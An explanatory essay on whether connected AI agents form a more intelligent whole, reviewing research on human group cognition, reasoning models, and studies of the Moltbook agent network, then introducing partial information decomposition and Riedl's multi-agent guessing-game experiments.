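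That argument is about consciousness and has little bearing on intelligence. The artificial body would do arithmetic, hold conversations and play chess exactly as well as the person whose mind the nation is copying. The nation also meets the standard that Block's lookup table fails, because it works out its replies by the same steps as a person. Someone can therefore agree with Block about pain and still call the nation intelligent, and we can ask what a network of AI agents can do without first settling whether the agents are conscious.

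The artificial body's behavior depends on the rules and connections, and hardly at all on the participants' own intelligence. Even if they were all mathematicians, the rules would make no use of mathematics, and nobody needs to know what the signals are about. If the same billion people used the same radios to chat about whatever they liked, the body would lie still. Moltbook is much more like the chatting than the copied mind.

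### Ship crews and working groups

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a real group that computes, the navigation team of a US Navy ship, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, the team has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. A sailor on each side of the ship measures the bearings of landmarks, which are their directions in degrees from north. Another sailor writes the bearings and the time in a log. Another draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship's position is the point where three of these lines cross.

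Nobody in the team performs the whole calculation. The group can also detect errors that a member couldn't detect alone. If the three bearing lines form a large triangle instead of meeting near a point, the plotter knows something is wrong, although each bearing looked fine to the sailor who took it.

Hutchins was aboard when the ship's gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour. The team then had to calculate each bearing by adding four numbers: the magnetic compass heading, a correction for the ship's metal, a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the landmark's angle from the bow. At first the sailors added the numbers in varying orders and divided the work haphazardly. After many attempts they settled into an efficient division of labour that none of them had planned.

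Hutchins concluded that, depending on how they are organised, groups "must have cognitive properties that are not predictable" from those of their members. His case supports this, but the team gains mostly speed and cross-checking. In open water, where there is more time, one sailor can take the bearings and plot them alone. The team therefore computes something that no member computes, but that one member could compute given enough time.

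Hutchins also studied only one kind of job, but intelligence in the sense used here has to cover many. Psychologists credit individuals with general intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether the same is true of groups.

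In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers used factor analysis, which is a way to find the underlying quantities, or factors, that best account for such correlations. If scores on the five tasks were unrelated, each factor would account for about a fifth of the variation. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.28, the first and strongest factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or about 42%. In the study it accounted for 43%, and the next factor for only 18%. On individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50%.

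Woolley and her colleagues called this factor *c*. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, its share was 44%. The factor also predicted results on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to calculate it. In the first study, it had a correlation of 0.52 with how well a group played checkers against a computer. The correlation for the group members' average intelligence was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance.

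Across the two studies, the correlations with *c* were as follows.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

The test of social sensitivity asked people to read feelings from pictures of eyes. Women scored higher on it, which seems to explain most of the link between *c* and the proportion of women in a group. The figure for speaking turns comes only from the groups that wore recording badges, and it means that groups did worse when a few people dominated the conversation. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

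Later researchers disputed much of this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies in 2017 and argued that a general factor explained little of the performance on many tasks, and that a few groups making little effort could produce such correlations between tasks. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or the proportion of women. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied in 2021 with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skills did.

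Some general factor therefore seems likely, but it is unclear how much it differs from the members' own intelligence. Even a well-established *c* would only rank groups against each other. A group can score high on it and still do worse than its best member would alone, so *c* is weaker support than its name suggests for the claim that intelligent parts can form a more intelligent whole.

### A debate inside one model

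In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models have already learned to use a form of group discussion, and that their long chains of reasoning succeed because they imitate a conversation between people with different points of view.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including a counterpart to each reasoning model built from the same base model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in the models' working: asking and answering questions, changing viewpoint, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. After they adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and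 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint.

One task for DeepSeek-R1 was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". Its reasoning included a trial phrase, followed by the objection that this "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original". Gemini divided DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the sentence among seven perspectives, including one for producing ideas and one for preserving the original meaning.

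Counting such behaviour can't show that it helps, so the researchers ran a causal test on a model with 8 billion weights that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature inside it that becomes active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They had the model attempt 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

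They also trained a smaller model on the puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, though it wasn't rewarded for this. Copies that had first studied example dialogues learned faster than copies that had studied monologues, reaching about 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28%.

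This is good evidence that some aspect of conversational writing helps small models with this kind of puzzle, but it is less clear that this aspect is social. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, and a careful person working alone also stops, says "wait" and checks. Gemini found several voices because the researchers had asked it to look for them. They did test it on transcripts of real debates, where it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker with two speakers and 69% with four. That shows it can separate real speakers, but not that a single model's working contains any. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the working is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

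The experiment also took place entirely in text that a single model wrote for itself, with no linked agents. If one model can produce useful disagreement on its own, that is a reason to want disagreement, but also to doubt that it requires a network.

### Cities, patchworks and colonies

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom were on that team, make a much broader claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They expect billions of people interacting with an even larger number of agents to produce "intelligence growing like a city, not a single meta-mind". They reject the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a single AI keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people.

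Like Pandey, they argue from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. The accounting system, they write, "was functionally more intelligent than he was". Agents could take this further, because an agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the job and merge the results.

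Robin Dunbar's evidence for the social brain hypothesis is that primates living in larger groups have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Individual brains and social groups grew together, so the hypothesis, which Evans and colleagues cite, is a poor example of a leap in intelligence without better brains. Evans and colleagues also write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models such as DeepSeek-R1, but the causal experiment used an 8-billion-weight imitation of the model and one type of puzzle, and the evidence for the large models is statistical.

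But they do not think contact between agents is enough. The same three wrote Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior* in the days after Moltbook's launch and took the site as a sign that the "Singularity will not be singular". In the later essay, they say Moltbook offers only "embryonic glimpses" of what they have in mind, and they ask developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. Their model is a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them.

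*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people can routinely do. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general. Each task would go to the agent that does it best, and the network would break up any task too hard for a single agent.

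Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. One agent can search for news and company filings, another can extract revenue and income from the filings, and a third can run code to find trends. A coordinating agent hands out these jobs and combines the results into an analysis that none of the agents could have produced alone.

The example works because each agent lacks the others' tools. A single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could attempt the whole report, as many agents now do. Tomašev and colleagues have other reasons to expect specialists, such as the limits of one agent's context window and the cost of using the best model for every small job. These are good reasons to build teams, but they concern efficiency as much as intelligence. If general-purpose work requires learning in unfamiliar environments and no agent in the network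 can do that, neither dividing up the work nor sending it to the best available agent will help, unless the agents can build that skill from ones they already have.

The hypothesis is testable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks their members can't solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. People can contribute, but only in narrow roles, while the network sets the goals and coordinates the work. They also say a patchwork can form only if the agents have different skills, ways to find and message one another, and low enough overhead for handing over work. Thousands of copies of one model with the same tools would not meet the first condition.

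By October 2026 the idea had a popular version in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, where Giansiracusa (2026) argues that the frontier of AI is no longer what each model can do by itself but "what a colony of them can accomplish together". In *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the science journalist Anil Ananthaswamy cautiously examines the comparison with insect colonies. Termites a few millimetres long build nests six or seven metres high. He also describes how researchers in Canada and Germany showed that simple agents such as bees, interacting by simple rules, can be mathematically equivalent to one larger agent that learns from many environments in parallel.

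That result is a real example of a whole with an ability its parts lack, because the swarm learns which option is best even if each bee only copies others. But this depends on how they copy. A bee that finds a good nest site advertises it for longer and wins more followers. If each bee instead copied another at random, however good the other's site was, the swarm would still reach agreement, but a site's chance of winning would equal the share of bees that favoured it at the start. If 90% began with a poor site, the swarm would choose it 90% of the time, the same as if one random bee decided.

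### Why linking alone is not enough

The examples from Minsky, Hutchins and the bee researchers are all arrangements that work. They can show that parts *can* form a more capable whole, but not that every way of connecting the parts produces one. Donny Winston reproduces Minsky's illustration of a box that holds a mouse. Each board stops the mouse from moving in only one direction, but together they contain it, so the box has an ability that its parts lack. The same boards nailed together in a stack would not contain the mouse.

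The same is true of intelligent parts. Suppose three agents each answer a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

- If all three answer separately and a coordinator takes the majority answer, at least two will be right 89.6% of the time.
- If the second and third agents read the first one's answer and repeat it, the group is right 80% of the time, exactly like one agent.
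- If a job has three stages, each agent does one, and nobody corrects mistakes, the job succeeds only 51.2% of the time.

Adding agents would improve the voting group but have no effect on the repeating group. A job with ten such stages would succeed only about 11% of the time. The agents are equally good in every case, so the differences in performance come from how they are connected. A single agent could also benefit from voting by answering three times, provided its mistakes were unrelated, so a comparison between a team and a single agent has to allow both the same amount of computation.

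Few people who write about the subject at length claim that agents produce intelligence however they are connected. Minsky says that agents produce intelligence when joined "in certain very special ways". Tomašev and colleagues come closest to the claim when they suggest that the collective intelligence of AI systems may grow with the number of agents and how densely they interact, but they are writing about coordinated systems. Tabarrok remarks that the emerging superintelligence is a network, without saying how its parts must be connected.

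Pandey is therefore right that "connectivity alone is not intelligence", and everyone from Minsky to Tomašev could accept this. But the second premise of the sceptical argument would be false if even one arrangement of pattern-matching agents reliably did what none of them can do alone. Whether Moltbook was such an arrangement depends on what its agents did with one another's posts.

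## What AI agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook let many capable agents read one another's posts but gave them no common task, so it is a natural test of whether connection alone adds anything. Several research teams have collected the site's posts and comments and looked for signs that the agents held conversations, influenced one another or solved problems together. Their work was harder because owners could tell their agents what to post at any time, and the site did not mark such posts.

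### Separating agents from their owners

Ning Li tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts their owners ordered. Without orders, an agent posts when its timer wakes it, so the gaps between its posts should be fairly even. An owner who orders a post makes the gaps less even. Li measured how uneven each agent's gaps were with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, how far a typical gap is from the average) divided by the average gap.

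Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 3, 5, 4, 3 and 5 hours between posts. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.9 hours, so the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.22. Another agent leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. The average is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6 hours, so the coefficient is 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as influenced by people.

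The data covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents during the site's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of these agents had posted at least five times, as Li required. Li classified 15.3% of those agents as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, with the rest in between.

Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six famous themes and found none with clearly regular timing. Accounts with irregular timing started talk of consciousness, the Crustafarian religion and the promotion of cryptocurrencies. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account whose timing was in the middle range. Li attributes this theme to people as well, because it became one-seventh as common after a security breach closed the site for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again. The phrase "my human" echoed Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their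 human with. The origin of the secret-language posts remained unclear.

Irregular timing is weaker evidence of human involvement than this method assumes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents still running in March and found that 99 had irregular timing, although the typical gap between actions was under four minutes. One agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 12 milliseconds. These were clearly programs working in bursts. The comparison isn't exact, because Li timed only posts and Zerhoudi's team also counted comments.

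Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that Moltbook changed its instructions on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, so that agents checked the site every half hour instead of every four hours. An agent that posted at every check might have had ten four-hour gaps between posts and then forty half-hour gaps. It would have kept to its schedule, but its coefficient would be 1.17, so Li's method would have classed it as influenced by people.

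The evidence from the shutdown is inconclusive. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened had irregular timing, and takes this to mean that people came back first. But the same paper attributes a later rise in regular posting to agents on timers resuming before people did. Li's work still gives good reason to doubt that any famous theme arose without people, but the 54.8% figure could be far off.

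The number of people behind the accounts is also unclear. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent for each of the 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to agent profiles. However, 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could have created many of them. Li found that four accounts had written nearly a third of the comments, almost all on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart.

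Owners also seem to have supplied some of the variety. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which draws on interviews with owners, argues that people keep their agents' posts novel, while the content otherwise becomes repetitive.

### Replies without conversation

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Nearly 95% of posts received a comment, and the median wait for the first one was 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates, including an advertisement for a joke cryptocurrency, made up 16% of everything posted.

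Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days and collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Only 40.4% of posts received any comment. Of the conversations that did start, 85.6% were flat, meaning that no comment received a reply, and in 91.4% the author of the post never joined in.

Another sign of conversation is reciprocity, the share of links between agents that go both ways. If agent A has commented on B's posts, the link is reciprocal when B has also responded to A. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a reciprocity of 3.3%, Holtz 19.7% and Li about 1%. Part of the difference comes from missing data, because Li had only 11.6% of the comments and would have missed many replies in return. All three figures are below the 22% to 60% that the Passau team cites for human platforms, although the 22% measures who follows whom on Twitter, not who replies to whom.

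The Passau team also used a language model trained on human debates to classify how comments related to the messages they answered. It classified 64.6% as having no argumentative connection to the earlier message, 34.2% as supporting it, 1.3% as rephrasing it, and 0.01% as disagreeing with it. A joke or a word of thanks can be a real response without being an argument, so 64.6% overstates how many comments ignored the earlier message. The near-absence of disagreement is more striking. It may partly reflect developers training models to be agreeable, but a classifier trained on human debates might also have missed very polite objections.

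The agents' instructions explain much of this behaviour. At each check, an agent fetched a list of steps from Moltbook's server and worked through it. It looked at the feed and might also comment or post. Until about 1 March, the list did not include checking for replies to the agent's own posts, and most agents never did so.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to compare the site before and after each change. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. When the instructions told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. General advice had little effect until the instructions listed it as a step. The drops were large and quick, but much else was changing on the site, so these comparisons can't isolate each cause.

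The new instructions of 1 March also made answering replies an agent's top priority. Authors took part in 13.1% of conversations before the change and 12.7% after it. The researchers had only four days of data from the later period, so it is uncertain whether better instructions would have produced conversations.

### Whether contact changed the agents

A separate team, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), asked in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* whether agents on Moltbook pick up the habits of the group, as people usually do when they spend time in one. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond the agent's own drift and the effect of outside events.

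To look for such changes, they converted 290,251 posts from the first twelve days into lists of numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to posts with similar meanings. The average post soon changed very little from day to day, but individual posts remained varied. Agents' posts did not move towards the average or in any other common direction.

Votes made no visible difference either. The researchers took ten posts in a row by one agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were more like the successful ones. They were not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

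The team also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another user's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If that post had influenced the agent, the later posts should have been closer to it in meaning than the earlier ones were. The agent's posts moved no closer to it than to a random post from the same day.

No agents became lasting leaders either. The researchers ranked agents each day with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to attention from those who receive a lot of it themselves. The top-ranked agents kept changing. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five received comments that named an account or post, and only one received valid recommendations.

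Li, Li and Zhou attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. Moltbook's archive is a kind of shared memory, but it couldn't give the agents common reference points because they mostly saw new posts and hardly ever consulted old ones. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through posts with fewer than ten upvotes.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving some of the agents a common record of past discussions. The measurements could also miss some learning, since an average over 20 posts would barely change if an agent copied one useful instruction. Agents can't learn from the votes on their posts if their harnesses never show them, and twelve days may be too short for customs to form. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) nevertheless supports the same conclusion. It tracked the 50 most used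 words in each of 20 Moltbook communities and could not distinguish their persistence from chance in any of them.

One behaviour that did spread widely was posting commands to "mint" joke cryptocurrencies. Li, Li and Zhou noticed thousands of these posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that they made up 64.1% of posts in the largest community, or about 40% of all posts on the site. Minting, unlike conversation, offered a chance to make money. Owners had that incentive too and could have told their agents to mint, so the spread isn't clear evidence that the agents learned it from one another.

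### Why human-looking statistics prove little

The largest study of Moltbook gives more support to the idea of an agent society. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents between the launch and 6 October. They removed threads that spam programs had flooded, which made up 0.8% of posts but held about half of the stored comments. They found many of the statistical regularities of human communities in the remaining threads.

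A few posts received huge numbers of comments while most received few or none, and community sizes were similarly uneven. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as earlier research had found on Twitter. This pattern held from February to August.

Moltbook also differed from Reddit. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many. In Moltbook discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three comments, almost regardless of the total. The Passau study found flatter threads, but it also counted the many discussions with only one or two comments.

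De Marzo, Marin and Garcia suggest that the regularities may be a sign of complex emergent behaviour like that of human groups. This is possible, but very simple rules can produce the same patterns. For example, copying alone can produce heavy-tailed distributions like those of comment counts and community sizes, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in, say, people's heights.

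In a simple model, two equally good posts start with one comment each. Each new agent picks an existing comment at random and adds its own under the same post, without reading or judging either post. When there are 100 comments in total, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about a 20% chance that one post has at least 90 of them. If the agents had chosen between the posts by tossing a coin, this would almost never happen. Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that this kind of rule produces a heavy tail if new items also keep arriving.

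Real agents can follow a rule almost as simple. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that left messages on a small public wiki in June. They built a model in which each newcomer either starts a page, with a probability of 26%, or picks one at random from the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits. The model does not use the pages' topics or past popularity. It predicts that 8.4% of pages will attract at least ten agents and 0.5% at least forty. The actual figures were 9.7% and 0.7%.

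Those agents were helping one another with a test, but a model with no purpose produced nearly the same curve. We therefore can't use a heavy tail to distinguish useful cooperation from blind copying. On Moltbook, the owners may also have contributed to the tail, since some set up scripts that posted all day and others lost interest after one post.

Attention on Moltbook was very concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. These figures are not good evidence of social sophistication, because they don't show whether the best contributions got the most attention.

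Holtz makes a similar point about "small-world" networks, in which a short chain of contacts links almost any two members. The average chain on Moltbook had 2.91 steps, slightly fewer than on Facebook in the early 2010s. But a single script that comments on every post would put everyone who posted within two steps of one another, even if none of them had read another's work. Replies and changes of behaviour are much better evidence of social life, and Moltbook did poorly on both.

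### Setting the network a problem

Apart from the 45 posts that asked for recommendations, these studies only observed the agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave the network problems with known answers. They disguised their accounts as ordinary agents, posted three kinds of problem and waited for others to respond.

The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many fields. The next hardest were school arithmetic problems, with the facts spread over comments by different test accounts. For example, the question in a post might be how many points a basketball player scored in four years, with her 40 games a year given in one comment and her 21 points a game in another. The easiest task was to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence.

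| Task | Posts | Posts with no response | What the responses achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the sequence |

The network solved 0.14% of the expert questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 15.7%. Nearly all of this gap comes from questions that received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the discussions reached 3 right answers, while the single models got 5 and 7. In a fourth discussion, one comment contained the right answer, but the agents did not settle on it. These counts are too small to show that discussion made the agents worse, and they give no evidence that it made them better.

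The researchers also checked whether the comments contained useful ideas. They removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as extra material for the same 35 questions. Three models did better than before, five did worse and one did the same. Separately, a language model judged 76.5% of the comments superficial or irrelevant.

The agents could be good at solving problems as a group even if they ignored the ones posted in the test. Agents on Moltbook got no reward for solving a stranger's problem, and their instructions didn't ask them to try. The test accounts may also have lacked standing on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's score from past votes was the best predictor of whether a post would receive comments. Spam may have buried some of the problems, too.

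Moltbook's results refute the claim that any linking of capable agents produces a more intelligent whole. The site had well over 100,000 active agents, many running on some of the best models of the time, and each could read what the others wrote. It still did far worse on the hard questions than one model working alone. The site's conditions were poor, but the claim is supposed to hold under any conditions. The site's growth also didn't start a self-sustaining process. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

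Moltbook can't show that connecting agents never helps, because most of its agents ignored one another. When agents attempted the arithmetic problems, they nearly always combined the scattered facts correctly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a team of agents, but a single agent with all the facts in its context window could have solved the same problems. To show that a group adds something, researchers need agents that use one another's messages and a way to measure what the group has that its members lack.

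## How to measure whether a group is more than its members

To test whether a group has something its members lack, researchers need a definition of "more than the sum of its parts" that they can check against data. The most developed one comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, because a single yes-or-no question settles it. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y:

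I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before learning X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer to a question, and an agent answers correctly 80% of the time. A reader has 1 bit of uncertainty before seeing the agent's answer and −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, after seeing it. The mutual information between the agent's answer and the truth is therefore about 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if the agent were always right or always wrong, since a reader could reverse answers that were always wrong.

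Mutual information can also measure how much two sources reveal together, but it can't show whether they repeat or complement each other. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. If both contain the same message, the recipient needs only one. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful without the other.

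### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate these cases, called partial information decomposition. It divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four amounts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together:

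I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Each source alone provides its unique information plus the redundant part, so I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁ and I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂.

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Many staircase lamps work this way, with a switch at each end of the stairs. Suppose the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, regardless of the other.

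| Lower switch | Upper switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

Someone who sees only that the lower switch is up still has no idea whether the lamp is on, because that also depends on the upper switch. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the lower switch alone provides 0 bits, as does the upper one. Someone who sees both switches knows whether the lamp is on, so together they provide 1 bit. Since Williams and Beer's four amounts can't be negative, Red, Un₁ and Un₂ must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

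Now suppose two people look at the lamp and each truthfully reports whether it is on. Either report gives the full bit, and hearing the other adds nothing, so the whole bit is redundant.

| Information about the lamp | Two switches | Two reports |
|---|---|---|
| From one source alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| From both together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Unique to either source | 0 bits | 0 bits |
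| Synergistic | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Most cases are harder, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Rearranging the equations gives

Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red

so nobody can calculate synergy without first deciding how to measure redundancy. Take an alarm that sounds only when two sensors both fire, where each fires half the time, independently of the other. One sensor provides 0.311 bits about the alarm and both provide 0.811, so the synergy is 0.189 bits plus the redundancy. A common rule takes the smaller of the two sources' mutual information as their redundancy, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. A method that Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through for the same rule gives 0.311 bits.

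### Riedl's guessing game

Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University, who had earlier studied collective intelligence in people, applied these ideas to language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Riedl had groups of ten agents play a guessing game designed for human groups. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Otherwise, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses, exchange messages or find out how many others are playing.

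Riedl's (2026) plain-language summary, also titled *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, too low. If they all move to 6, it is 60, too high. Agents that all reason alike will go back and forth between the two. They would win if five guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but the feedback doesn't indicate which agents should guess which number.

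Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

- The plain prompt gave the rules and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the range that was still possible.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who is fond of classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt added to the persona an instruction to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for working out what others think.

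Riedl measured each agent's guess against an equal share of the target, and calculated the group's error as the total of the guesses minus the target. Riedl reduced both measures to "high" or "low", then used several tests to look for information that the agents had only together.

The whole-group test measures how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next, then subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts that next error. A positive score suggests that the group carries information its members lack, but a negative score is weak evidence that it doesn't. If ten identical agents all alternate between high and low guesses, the group's error predicts the next error perfectly, giving 1 bit, and so does each agent's guess. The score is 1 − 10 = −9 because the test subtracts the same bit ten times.

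The pair test measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their next pair of guesses, and takes the median over all 45 pairs. The triplet test measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether they predict it better than the best two of the three. A separate statistical test checks for lasting differences between agents.

Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled copies of the same data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps every total but destroys any lasting roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds, which breaks the links between earlier and later play. Riedl also simulated simple agents that always guess the midpoint, and checked what remained in the real data after removing the behaviour these agents would produce. Groups of these agents rarely win unless the target divides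 evenly by ten.

### Synergy with every prompt, but not more wins

The table shows the main results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group synergy above shuffled data | yes, p < 10⁻¹⁵ | yes, p < 10⁻⁶ | yes, p = 0.02 |
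| Groups that individually passed the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's error | no, p = 0.97 | no, p = 0.85 | yes, p < 10⁻¹³ |

There were signs of synergy with all three prompts, but only the theory-of-mind groups showed what Riedl calls goal-directed complementarity, in which agents make different contributions that fit together to serve the group's aim. Agents in these groups had the most distinct lasting roles, and three agents' guesses helped predict how far the group would miss. Some agents also reasoned about their partners. One chose the midpoint and expected clever companions to "flank me with 8 and 10".

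This evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the whole-group test on their own, fewer than the 5% expected to pass by chance. The strong results come from pooling hundreds of groups, so they don't show that any particular group is synergistic. The theory-of-mind groups did worst on the pair test, which measures emergence capacity, although the summary page describes them as having "strong, sustained emergence capacity". When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups passed with the simulated agents as the control, and only they failed with a simpler correction for trends over time.

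The triplet result doesn't isolate synergy either, because it counts all the information in three agents' guesses, including any that overlaps. In the theory-of-mind groups, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than the best two did. Riedl therefore describes the stable state these groups reached as "informationally redundant".

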